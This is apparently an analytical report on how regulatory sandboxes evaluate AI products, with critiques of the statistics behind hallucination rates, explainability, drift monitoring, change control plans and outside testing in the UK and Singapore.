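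If omissions were rated more cautiously, as severe as GPT-4o's hallucinations, SmartGuideline's score would rise from 2 to 6. The early version's score would be at least 9, because its omissions were more frequent than GPT-4o's hallucinations, which scored 3 for likelihood.

AutoMedica also gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations a severity of 1 because it hadn't seen any. But severity measures how much harm an error would do, not how often it happens. An invented drug dose would be just as dangerous from SmartGuideline as from GPT-4o. With a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 1, the score would be 3.

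The count of omissions excluded the most dangerous ones. Suppose SmartGuideline recommends the right drug but leaves out that pregnant women mustn't take it. This isn't an omission under AutoMedica's definition, because the system gave an answer, and it may not be a hallucination either, because everything it wrote is true. The share of accurate answers, the trial's main measure of usefulness, might have reflected such cases, but MHRA gives no figure for it.

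### An old baseline

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was a reasonable comparison when AutoMedica ran the study in February 2025, but it is now several generations old. Current models may hallucinate less on these questions, or in different ways, so the 5.3% is no guide to what doctors would get from a general-purpose model today.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RAG. SmartGuideline had its own library, stricter rules on when to refuse, and, at least in the early version, a setting that always chose the most likely next word. Any of these could have reduced hallucinations. To measure retrieval's effect, AutoMedica would have to run the same LLM with and without the library and keep everything else constant. AutoMedica didn't have time to test whether the approach works with other models.

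The MHRA nevertheless recommended that official guidance encourage RAG. It added that companies should test for other errors, such as omissions, after making such a change.

### Asking the same question ten times

An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so AutoMedica also tested repeatability. It put 1,000 queries to SmartGuideline ten times each and compared the answers.

Two of its measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. The scores were 0.58 and 0.69; identical texts would score 1. Two others, based on the language models BERT and SBERT, compare meaning; their scores were 94% and 97%. So the wording varied a good deal while the content stayed similar. MHRA calls the outputs "deterministic" in its summary, but a deterministic system would have produced the same text every time.

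These measures can miss the differences that matter most. "Give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" are nearly identical as text, and software that compares meaning may also rate them as very similar. Averages also hide rare failures. If 990 queries had an average similarity of 97% and the other ten only 50%, the average would be 96.5%, a drop few readers would notice even though one query in a hundred produced conflicting advice.

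A more useful measure would be the share of queries for which the clinical advice changed in any of the ten answers. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in a later workshop on AI diagnostics similarly thought reproducibility should mean reaching the same clinical interpretation under equivalent conditions, even if the numerical output differs slightly. Doctors would have to judge which changes in wording alter the advice, but they could start with the least similar answers.

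### OncoFlow: explaining what a model did

OncoFlow is a tool for the specialist teams that meet to discuss cancer patients. It extracts facts from pathology and radiology reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. Its developers tested it on breast cancer, using 12,000 anonymised reports from a London hospital trust.

The developers expected simple systems to be easier to explain and LLMs to be better at the task. Hand-written rules, which anyone can inspect, worked for dates and numbers but did badly on complex reports. LLMs extracted the relevant data with up to 90% accuracy, so the developers had to explain a system whose workings nobody can read directly.

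They used two established tools, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input influenced an output. SHAP takes inputs away in different combinations and averages the effect. Suppose a model considers two facts about a patient, whether the cancer has spread and how large the tumour is, and gives the following probabilities of recommending a certain drug:

| Facts the model receives | Probability of recommending the drug |
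|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Tumour size only | 20% |
| Spread only | 60% |
| Both | 80% |

Adding information about spread raises the probability by 50 percentage points if the model has no other information (from 10% to 60%), and by 60 points if it already has the tumour size (from 20% to 80%). SHAP assigns spread the average, 55 points. Tumour size likewise gets 15 points, the average of 10 and 20. The two add up to 70 points, equal to the difference between 10% and 80%. With dozens of inputs there are too many combinations to try, so the software usually estimates the averages.

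LIME explains a model's output for one case at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a report, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple formula to these results, and the formula's weights are the explanation. These weights may not hold for a very different patient.

For data extraction, SHAP ranked distant spread of the cancer and HER2 status as the most influential features (HER2 is a protein that affects the choice of treatment). For treatment suggestions, LIME ranked lymph node involvement and tumour size among the most influential. Because the two tools were applied to different tasks, these results don't show whether they agree. Running both on the same task would have been a simple way to check.

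### Why approval is not enough

OncoFlow also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and 15 valued knowing how much weight each clinical feature had. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were happy with a short summary. All 16 wanted to know about uncertainty in some form.

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 75% who called understanding extremely important is wide, from about 48% to 93%. The survey measured what clinicians want from an explanation, which is useful for designing the product but can't show whether an explanation is true.

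An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. Suppose a model has learned that reports from one clinic usually lead to a certain drug, and it recommends the drug whenever it sees the clinic's name. Its explanation, however, cites tumour size and HER2 status. An oncologist would probably approve of this explanation, because she would consider those factors herself. She can judge whether the reasons are medically sensible, but she cannot see whether the model used them. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could do harm by making her trust a recommendation she would otherwise have questioned.

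SHAP and LIME are less prone to this problem than an explanation written by the model, because they measure how the output responds to changes in the input. But they are approximations, and they often rely on artificial cases that would never occur in practice, such as a pathology report with half its words missing. Participants in the explainability workshop heard a similar warning, drawn from MHRA's earlier work, that these methods often add a layer of interpretation without really revealing how the "black box" works.

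OncoFlow also had the model write out its reasoning, and the developers found that this made errors easier to trace. However, the written reasoning is also LLM output and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Testers can check faithfulness without asking clinicians. They could delete the words that SHAP ranks highest from a few hundred reports, delete the same number of random words from copies of those reports, and compare how often the model's output changes. If deleting the top-ranked words makes no more difference than deleting random ones, the ranking isn't faithful. Testers could also train a model to rely on a known shortcut, such as the clinic's name, and see whether SHAP identifies it.

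A different test, which needs clinicians, is whether explanations help them catch mistakes. Half the clinicians could see recommendations with explanations and the other half could see recommendations alone, with some deliberately wrong recommendations in both groups. If the explanations work, clinicians who see them should reject more of the wrong recommendations but no more of the right ones. MHRA's account of OncoFlow does not include this experiment or a test of faithfulness.

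SmartGuideline's results have the same weakness. AutoMedica asked 19 trainee GPs to try the product, and 83% found the answers they rated moderately or strongly explainable. The product's citations are easier to check, however, because a doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the answer without knowing how the model produced it.

### Measuring AI diagnostics

In the second phase, MHRA looked at diagnostic products that analyse images of tissue. The difficulty was choosing a standard to measure them against.

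Panakeia's PANProfiler Colorectal predicts a genetic feature of bowel cancer from an ordinary microscope image, which could save a separate laboratory test. The usual measures for such a product are sensitivity (the share of patients with the feature who test positive) and specificity (the share of patients without it who test negative). Calculating either requires knowing which patients actually have the feature.

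If the laboratory test used for comparison is sometimes wrong, the figures mostly measure how often the AI and the laboratory test agree. If the laboratory is right 95% of the time, a perfect AI would agree with it in only 95% of cases. An AI that is also right 95% of the time, but makes its mistakes independently, would agree with it in 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Reading 90.5% as the AI's accuracy would understate how accurate it is. MHRA concluded that measures of agreement may be more appropriate when the comparator is imperfect.

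Panakeia also proposed a "test replacement rate", the share of cases in which the AI gives a definite result and so could replace the laboratory test. Like the omission rate for SmartGuideline, it shows whether a product gets its accuracy by leaving out difficult cases. A device that gives a result for 60 of 100 patients and gets 57 right is 95% accurate. One that gives a result for 90 and gets 81 right is 90% accurate, but it gives 24 more patients a correct result. Which device is better depends on how much more harm nine wrong results would do than three.

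Octopath raised the opposite problem, because its product may be better than the pathologists it was compared with. The software looks for dividing cells, or mitoses, in images of tumours. It found 32% more than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real.

A test that treats human opinion as the truth can count a system's correct answers as errors. Suppose pathologists mark 100 mitoses, all of them real, and the software marks the same 100 plus 32 others. Measured against the pathologists' marks, only 76% of the software's detections are correct. If the stain shows that 28 of the 32 extra ones are real, the true figure is 97%, and the pathologists missed 28 of 128 mitoses. These numbers are invented, since MHRA doesn't give the actual proportion and treats Octopath's evidence as illustrative.

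Participants in the workshop on AI diagnostics still accepted pathologists' opinions as a benchmark if the company justified the choice. For systems that outperform people, they also wanted evidence such as patients' survival, which is better but can take years to collect.

They agreed that sensitivity and specificity should remain essential and that companies could add other measures if they had good reason to. They were less sure whether the measures should be chosen by the regulator or by the manufacturer, which has an obvious conflict of interest.

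Many participants wanted independent organisations to maintain reference datasets, so that companies couldn't develop and test a product on the same images. These datasets would have to include variation between laboratories, borderline cases and a wide range of patients. They would also need updating, because repeated tests against the same images might miss changes in a product that keeps evolving.

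### Testing the methods themselves

The Airlock's next project, a sandbox for AI in mental health, is more directly about evaluation. MHRA and NICE launched it on 23 November 2026 as part of a programme funded by the Wellcome charity. According to MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), developers, clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness will help look for proportionate ways to evaluate and regulate these products. NICE will use the sandbox to work out how to handle AI in its own assessments, trying new approaches in a laboratory where they won't affect live decisions.

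The sandbox has only just opened for applications. Measurement will be harder than in the pilot, because there is no guideline against which to check a conversation about despair, and harm may develop over weeks. A judge like the one Philips tested, which rewarded recommendations even when they were inappropriate, could do badly here, because sometimes the best thing a chatbot can do is ask another question or pass the user to a person.

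The earlier projects tested fewer methods than their results might suggest. Philips came closest to testing a method, because its radiologists checked the AI judge's scores. Their checks showed that this judge, with these instructions, wasn't ready to be used without human review, but they couldn't show how many serious errors it would miss.

AutoMedica's trial mainly tested its product, SmartGuideline. The results are decent evidence that SmartGuideline hallucinated less than GPT-4o on questions about guidelines, but AutoMedica took the reviewers' counts as correct. MHRA gives no figure for how often two reviewers agreed that an answer was a hallucination. With little extra work, AutoMedica could have tested the reviewers by adding 50 answers with known errors to the ones they checked. If they had found 45, the company could have estimated that they were missing roughly 10% of real hallucinations.

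TORTUS makes software that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. In the second phase, it tested two safeguards in both virtual and real-world settings. One removed hallucinated content and worked in both. The other, meant to stop users from manipulating the system, significantly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the real-world tests, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

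The virtual test may have measured resistance to attack well, but it did not reliably predict how much the safeguard would improve ordinary notes. TORTUS found this out only because it ran the safeguard in both settings. MHRA could ask for the same comparison in the mental health sandbox, for example to check whether a chatbot that responds safely to scripted messages about self-harm also recognises vaguer hints in real conversations.

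## Methods for systems already in use: drift, over-reliance and updates

TORTUS found a gap in its virtual test by running the same safeguards on real consultations. But a real-world test also covers only a short part of a product's life. A hospital may use an AI tool for chest X-rays for years. During that time, the hospital may replace its scanners or see more of a particular disease, its staff may come to trust the tool and check it less, and the provider may update the model. After any of these changes, the original test results may no longer describe how well the tool works.

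Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or outputs that can lower its performance. Hospitals often get a confirmed diagnosis late or not at all, so they cannot compare every AI output with one, which would be the most direct way to detect drift. Monitoring therefore relies on indirect signs, and a sandbox can test how reliably those signs indicate drift.

### X-ray tools in Leeds and Glasgow

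Newton's Tree, the fourth company in the Airlock's pilot, built a dashboard called FAMOS that tracks three such signs: the quality of the input images, how often the AI reports each finding, and how often staff agree with it. The pilot report gave only interim results. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues published the final results in September 2026 in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Their team, which included Newton's Tree staff, ran two commercial AI tools on old X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. The paper doesn't specify which site is which, but its descriptions of the staff match MHRA's accounts of Leeds for the first site and Glasgow for the second.

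To check image quality, software converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged the X-rays whose numbers were furthest from the average. It flagged 78 of the Leeds images, and about 90% of these had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient, which makes the flags useful to a radiology department. But the number of flags doesn't show how good the batch was. The team set the cut-off just above the level that separates the most unusual tenth of the same images, a method that would flag slightly under 10% of any batch. To detect drift, a hospital would have to set the cut-off on one batch and keep it for later ones.

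For the AI's output, the team kept a running score for each finding. Suppose that, given the patients' age and sex, a tool should report a certain finding in 10% of X-rays. If the odds of a positive result doubled, the rate would rise to about 18%. The score compares these two possibilities:

- when the tool reports the finding, the score rises by ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.6
- when it doesn't, the score falls by about 0.1, since ln(0.82/0.90) ≈ −0.1

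The score tends to fall when the true rate is 10% and climb when it is 18%. An alarm goes off when the score passes a limit. The team chose this limit by simulation so that a stable tool would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They use a second score to detect a halving of the odds.

Four alarms went off at Leeds. One tool seemed to report cloudiness in the upper lungs too often and two changes to the aorta too rarely, while the other reported too many masses in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor had updated its model, so the alarms came from a change in the patients or images, or from chance. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for running many checks at once. If the two tools had 40 findings between them, each with two scores, one would expect four false alarms.

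The equivalent Glasgow data were lost because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team extracted them too late. This is unfortunate because Glasgow was probably the more interesting site. In the interim analysis, its images had twice as many artefacts (marks caused by things like jewellery) and fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals.

The study showed that the dashboard works technically, with results appearing after 20 seconds on average, but not how much drift it would catch. Testers could measure this by creating drift on purpose. Halfway through a run, they could switch to images from another scanner or to an older version of the AI tool, then record how long the alarm takes to go off.

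### Why agreement rose in Glasgow

The strongest claims were about agreement, the share of the AI's outputs that staff accepted. Four members of staff at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. In Leeds, agreement began at about 72% and didn't change significantly. In Glasgow, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth (p = 0.02), equivalent to each person accepting about two more outputs in the tenth session than in the first.

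Early accounts treated this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. MHRA's summary of the pilot reported "a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital. The chief executive of Newton's Tree wrote in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* that one site "showed higher automation bias".

The final analysis doesn't justify either statement. Luis and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate automation bias from well-founded trust, because nobody established which AI outputs were right, though they still mention "evolving automation bias" in their abstract. Of the four Glasgow readers, one agreed with the AI more and more often and another less and less often, but none crossed the limits for a confirmed change. A rough comparison of the trends at the two sites gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05,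 based on eight people.

Even if the difference between the sites is real, its cause is unclear. According to MHRA, three of the Leeds readers were radiographers with over ten years' experience and the fourth was a trainee, while all four in Glasgow were trainees. The Leeds group worked between nine and five, and the Glasgow group worked irregular hours, including night shifts and early mornings. Because the less experienced group also worked the more tiring hours, the study doesn't show which factor mattered. A better design would have had both groups do half their sessions by day and half at night.

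There are also more ordinary explanations. The team didn't balance the cases for difficulty, so easier X-rays may have come up later. Rejecting an output also meant choosing a reason from a menu, and someone at the end of a night shift might click "Accept" just to avoid that extra step.

### Telling trust from over-reliance

Suppose an AI tool is right on 80 of 100 X-rays and wrong on 20. The table shows two ways agreement could rise from 70% to 83%.

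| | Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65 | 5 | 70% |
| Later, if staff have learned when to trust the tool | 78 | 5 | 83% |
| Later, if staff have stopped checking | 68 | 15 | 83% |

A dashboard that tracks only agreement would look the same in both cases. The two differ in how often staff accept wrong outputs, and measuring that requires examples where someone knows the right answer.

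*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI gave a false negative and 14 on which it gave a false positive. On the false negatives, radiologists working alone had 32% higher sensitivity than radiologists using the AI. This is much better evidence of over-reliance than a rising agreement rate.

Hospitals could do something similar on a small scale by mixing a few old X-rays that the tool got wrong into each review session. Two per session would have given the four Glasgow readers 80 decisions on wrong outputs, 40 in each half of the study. That is enough to detect a rise in the share they accepted from 25% to 75%, but probably not from 25% to 40%.

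Other signs of over-reliance are easier to measure but just as ambiguous. Participants in the workshop behind MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback from users. But staff may speed up because the tool is helping. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports on a study of four commercial tools in which some radiologists saved 6 to 17 seconds per X-ray. Accuracy didn't improve and false positives increased, which reading times alone would not have shown.

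Over-reliance may also get worse as a product improves. With TORTUS's hallucination filter on, only about 11 in 1,000 pieces of text in its real-world notes were unsupported by the consultation. A doctor who checks every line will usually find nothing wrong, and may well stop checking. Participants in another MHRA workshop called this a "reliance bias paradox". A human check that worked in a sandbox may be much weaker two years later, so testers would have to measure it again.

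### Agreeing on updates in advance

If every small update needed a new assessment, providers might put off useful improvements. As a compromise, the provider and the body that assesses the product can agree on a predetermined change control plan before it goes on sale. The plan specifies which updates the provider may make without new approval, how the provider will test them and what results they must achieve.

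UK law had no formal provision for such plans during the Airlock's second phase. According to the MHRA, a draft 2026 regulation contains one, but only for devices that an outside body oversees. It does not cover products like TORTUS, which the manufacturer certifies itself.

NHS England's plan for its discharge-summary tool, Safe Summarisation, covered changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying LLM and monitoring. Each type of change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off. The measures used to monitor the tool, such as its hallucination rate and the completeness of its summaries, were also used to assess updates. An update could not go ahead if a result missed its threshold.

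This link is sensible, but allowing changes to the monitoring creates a loophole. Suppose a new version of the tool omits more information, and the provider also adjusts the LLM judge that scores completeness. The score could stay the same while the summaries get worse. The provider should run the old and new judges on the same summaries before using the new one to approve anything.

Replacing the LLM is a harder case. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* asks, for example, whether a plan could cover an upgrade from Claude 3.7 to 4.6. Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that changing to a different version would usually fall outside a plan. The Safe Summarisation project found that the change could count as major or minor, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and had a similar reasoning architecture. A shared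 family name is weak evidence that two models make the same mistakes, so the provider would still have to compare them on the same records.

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. DeepX Health, which makes a tool that helps triage suspected skin cancers, explored whether a plan could let clinicians reduce in stages the share of the AI's outputs they confirm, much as Utah does with prescriptions. The model would stay the same, but more of its mistakes could reach patients.

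Small changes can also add up. If a plan allows each update to raise the omission rate by half a percentage point, six permitted updates could take it from 2% to 5%. Workshop participants wanted plans to track this cumulative effect. The simplest way is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version originally approved.

That comparison needs a stable set of test cases, but some products expand beyond what the original set covers. Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases, and its developers expect to add genes as researchers characterise them. The original test set can't measure how well the tool recognises a gene added later. The developers could keep the old cases to check whether performance on them has dropped, and report results on the new cases separately.

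### Statistically significant or clinically important

A threshold in a change control plan has to separate real changes from chance, and harmful changes from harmless ones. MHRA found that companies in all three of the second phase's subject areas had trouble with this distinction. Here are two invented results from an update to a discharge-summary tool:

| Fault | Before the update | After the update | p-value |
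|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a heading | 4,000 of 200,000 summaries (2.0%) | 4,400 of 200,000 (2.2%) | about 0.00001 |
| Leaves out a severe drug allergy | 2 of 200 patients with one (1%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | about 0.28 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the update had no effect. The increase in headings is almost certainly real but hardly matters. The increase in missing allergies could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that the tool now endangers three times as many patients. An automatic rule that blocks an update whenever p is below 0.05 would block this one because of the headings and ignore the missing allergies.

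The provider should use synthetic records to settle the second question rather than wait for more patients. It could write 2,000 records of patients with severe allergies and run both versions on them. If the rates really are 1% and 3%, that test would almost certainly show the difference.

Eye2Gene can't always get enough cases, because the diseases are rare and genetic tests may be slow or inconclusive. Octopath's software for finding dividing cells in tumours had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied notably from week to week. The MHRA attributes the variation to changes in the patient population, but if each weekly figure came from 100 positive cases, chance alone would often move it anywhere between 85% and 97%.

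Averages can also hide serious changes. DeepX was concerned about patients with darker skin, who are underrepresented in UK dermatology data. Suppose they make up 5% of cases, and the tool's sensitivity for them falls from 90% to 70% while staying at 95% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity would fall by just one percentage point.

### When a note-taker or a wellness coach starts giving advice

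Some changes affect a product's function more than its performance. The manufacturer's stated purpose for a product determines whether it counts as a medical device and how strictly the law regulates it. An LLM can go beyond that purpose without anyone planning it.

TORTUS is supposed to record what happened in a consultation, not to influence the diagnosis. Its developers built a test for drift from this purpose, which they describe in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Software split each note into short pieces and flagged those without support in the consultation. An LLM judge then assessed whether each flagged piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If the judge found that any piece could, the whole note counted as having drifted.

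Without safeguards, 39% of real-world notes had drifted, compared with 20% with both safeguards on. In one virtual example, the tool wrote that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work, although nobody had said so. A doctor who believed it might rule out a lung disease too early.

The 39% sounds worse than it is. On average, only 2.9% of the pieces in a note were at fault. If a note has 17 pieces and each has a 2.9% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.971^17, or about 39%. A longer note is more likely to fail even if its text is equally good. The question about "any other" decision is also very broad, since most things in a medical note could affect a decision somehow. In the virtual tests this category accounted for most of the drift. (The company puts it at 12% of notes with both safeguards on, which can't be right if only 10% had drifted in total.)

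The test also favours the safeguard that works by removing unsupported text, because that is all it counts. And it may miss the shift it is meant to find. If a patient describes tiredness and a low haemoglobin result, and the tool adds "probably iron deficiency anaemia", the software might treat that as supported by the consultation. The judge would then never see it, although the tool has suggested a diagnosis. A tester could close this gap by checking instead whether the doctor said each piece of text or the tool inferred it.

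Numan, a digital healthcare company, has the same problem with Nu, an AI health coach that it presents as a wellness product. Numan wants Nu to explain users' blood test results. In the MHRA workshop, participants felt that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day was ordinary lifestyle advice, but might be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They didn't think a disclaimer was enough to keep a product outside the rules. They also worried that a coach that stores symptoms, has access to blood results and tailors its answers may act like a medical device, even if each feature seems harmless alone.

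Numan took part only in the workshop, so there are no test results. A reasonable test would put the same 200 questions to Nu under all eight on/off combinations of the three features, producing 1,600 answers. Clinicians who didn't know which combination they were reading would mark every answer that named a likely disease or suggested a change in treatment. Numan could repeat the test before each release, and if the number of marked answers jumped, the results would show which combination had caused it. Outside doctors might notice the same change through their patients, and workshop participants described them as possible "smoke detectors".

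### Setting the alarm and answering it

None of these projects settled how much drift should trigger action. In MHRA's workshop on continuous monitoring, one suggestion was to investigate any 5% deviation from a benchmark, which could mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. If a tool normally reports a finding in 10% of X-rays, a relative increase of 5% would bring that rate to 10.5%, while an increase of five percentage points would bring it to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller change, a hospital would need about 58,000 X-rays from before the change and as many from after it. For the larger change, it would need about 700 from each period.

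In the Glasgow study, a simple rule that triggered an investigation after any change of five percentage points or more would have flagged the rise from 71% to 83%. The study's own limits for individual readers never triggered an investigation. But the simple rule would also have raised many false alarms, because each session produced only 72 decisions. If the true agreement rate had stayed at 70%, chance alone would have moved about a third of the sessions by five points or more.

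Participants in the workshop suggested two thresholds, a low one for closer monitoring and a high one for intervention. This makes sense if the first response is easy to carry out. If staff agree with the AI increasingly often, for example, the hospital could run a session with known AI errors mixed in. It would retrain staff or suspend the tool only if they accepted too many of the errors.

The high threshold should depend on how many patients could be harmed before anyone acts. If a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a week and drift causes five more missed findings per thousand, a four-week delay adds about 20 missed findings. That may be tolerable if the findings are old rib fractures, but not if they are tumours. Participants leaned towards local thresholds for this reason, and the standard on medical risk management advises against universal ones. However, hospitals with different thresholds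 may react differently to the same fault.

Responsibility for monitoring is just as unsettled. Manufacturers have the ultimate legal duty to monitor their devices, but on the FAMOS dashboard they see only anonymised trends. The hospital can look at individual cases but can't repair the model. MHRA can compare trends across hospitals, but it doesn't tell manufacturers how to monitor drift. Workshop participants thought hospital managers could handle some alarms about staff behaviour, while manufacturers must report wrong diagnostic results to MHRA. Some feared that MHRA would receive so many of these reports that it would miss the serious ones.

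An alarm could therefore go off on three screens while each organisation waits for another to respond. The organisations could rehearse their response in a sandbox before a real fault occurs. Their plan would name who checks the alarm, who can suspend the tool and how long each has to act. Testers would then introduce a fault without warning and time the response. The Airlock's third phase would be a good place to try this.

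## How government, companies and independent testers divide the work

Sandbox tests need a clear division of work as much as later monitoring does. Current programmes divide the work in very different ways, and the table compares four arrangements. The last isn't a regulatory sandbox, but the people running sandboxes can learn from it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who sees the results |
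|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Airlock | The company, with the regulator's advice | The company | Mostly the company, which usually supplies its own data and test environment | The company sees everything, the regulator sees what the company reports, and the public gets case studies |
| Singapore's AI assurance pilot | The company and its tester | An outside testing firm | Left open by the ground rules | The company and the tester, with published case studies |
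| UK AI Live Testing | The firm, the regulator and a technical partner | The same three together | The regulator and its partner provide support, and the firm supplies its own system and staff | All three, with a public report at the end |
| Government AI institutes | The institute, within the access the developer allows | The institute | Mostly the government | The institute and the developer, and sometimes the public |

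### The company tests and the regulator advises

In the AI Airlock's second phase, the participants ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA helped them shape their hypotheses, refine the regulatory questions and choose test methods. Participants then wrote their own case studies, which the MHRA drew on for its programme report.

The MHRA describes these case studies as the participants' "independent perspectives" and doesn't adopt them as policy, but the participants are reporting on their own products. TORTUS, for example, built the filter that removes hallucinations from its clinical notes, tested it, analysed the results and wrote the account. It found that the filter cut the share of text that went beyond the product's purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests, and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real-world tests. No outside body oversees how TORTUS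 monitors the software after release, either.

These figures deserve some trust because TORTUS published unflattering results. The filter removed about 86% of the stray text in the virtual tests but only about 55% in the real-world tests, which a company that only wanted good publicity could have skipped.

Even so, a company that tests its own product makes dozens of small decisions, such as which consultations to include and how to word the LLM judge's instructions. Even an honest team can favour its own product in each of them.

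An outside check needn't be expensive, because a tester can rescore a small sample. If a company scored 1,000 notes and got 5% of the scores wrong, a tester who rescored 60 notes at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). Rescoring wouldn't reveal whether the company had chosen easy consultations. To check that, the authority could pick the dates itself and ask for every consultation on those days.

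### Companies paired with specialist testers

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, outside firms did the testing instead of the companies that deployed the AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how it matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places.

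According to the AI Verify Foundation, each application in the pilot had to use at least one LLM or multimodal model and be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. Testers measured how the application behaved instead of reviewing the company's procedures, and they had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

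The last rule matters because an application can fail in ways that a test of its model alone would miss. An LLM might correctly advise calling an ambulance for chest pain with sweating. But if a medical chatbot's software shortens long conversations before passing them to the LLM, it may cut the mention of chest pain.

One pair was the testing firm Resaro and Tookitaki, whose tool FinMate writes case summaries for people investigating possible money laundering. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), the two first worked out which aspects of performance mattered most to investigators. In the programme, Resaro also chose measures, selected evaluators and assembled representative test data.

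Deciding what to test was one of the hardest parts. The right test depends heavily on the use, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer hallucinations than an internal helpdesk. The testing has concentrated on five risks: hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. A draft set of voluntary testing guidelines, the Starter Kit, followed. According to the AI Verify Foundation's list, it covered only four risks, and biased decisions were not among them. A company that used the draft as its whole test plan could therefore have failed to notice that its hiring assistant marked down older applicants.

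The organisers also found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to a statement reported by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. They concluded that human review alone can't keep up with the volume of output, so testers need LLM judges but must design them carefully and calibrate them against human reviewers. The radiologists' checks on Philips's judge in the Airlock are consistent with this conclusion.

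Calibration can change a result considerably. Suppose a judge flags 10% of an application's answers as hallucinations. Experts check a sample and find that the judge catches 80% of real hallucinations but also flags 5% of good answers. If p is the true rate, then

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.10

which gives p ≈ 6.7%, a third lower than the judge's figure. The correction matters even more for a good product. If only 1% of its answers were hallucinations, the same judge would still flag almost 6%, and most of those flags would be false.

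The pilot's design makes it hard to compare the testing firms' methods, because there were almost as many testers as applications. Suppose tester A finds hallucinations in 4% of application X's answers, and tester B finds them in 16% of application Y's. Y looks four times as bad. Here is what might have happened if both testers had checked both applications:

| | Application X | Application Y |
|---|---|---|
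| Tester A | 4% | 8% |
| Tester B | 8% | 16% |

In this invented example, Y is only twice as bad as X, and tester B finds twice as many hallucinations as tester A in the same product. If the organisers had paired A with Y and B with X, the two applications would have looked equally good. If four testers each checked the same four applications, they would run 16 tests, about as many as the pilot's 17 pairings, and the results would show how much a score depends on the tester.

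Using an outside firm also doesn't guarantee independence. The pilot aimed partly to lay the foundations for a market in AI assurance, where a tester who finds many faults may lose clients to one who finds few. An authority could reduce this pressure by assigning testers to companies and paying them from a common fund.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had arranged tests of 30 applications from 14 industries. If that total includes the pilot's 17, the new programme added 13 in about ten months. Many participants have moved to continuous testing because their applications keep changing. Sector regulators can join to develop their own testing guidelines, but the programme mainly brings companies and testers together and does not work like a traditional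 regulatory sandbox.

### A regulator and its technical partner

The FCA takes a more direct part in AI Live Testing, its programme for AI in live markets. It has help from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI systems. Participation is voluntary, and firms with a working proof of concept compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025).

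The first cohort joined in October 2025, according to Towers (2026), the head of the FCA's data science unit. It had seven firms, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The second has eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and began testing in April 2026, according to the FCA (2026). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, was in both cohorts, so 14 firms have taken part in total, although the FCA describes the second cohort as "eight new firms". The second cohort's projects include detecting money laundering, explaining credit scores to customers and "agentic payments", in which an AI system pays on a customer's behalf.

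Advai (2025) says its task is to examine how firms develop and test AI, identify which assurance methods work and spread good practice. This is close to testing evaluation methods, and Advai is well placed to do it because it sees several firms' methods side by side. *Live Updates*, a tracker of regulatory news, lists three phases: discovery, "framework validation", and quantitative and qualitative testing of the AI system. If the second phase examines whether a firm's evaluation method is sound, it provides a check missing from the six-stage procedure that Buscemi and colleagues proposed.

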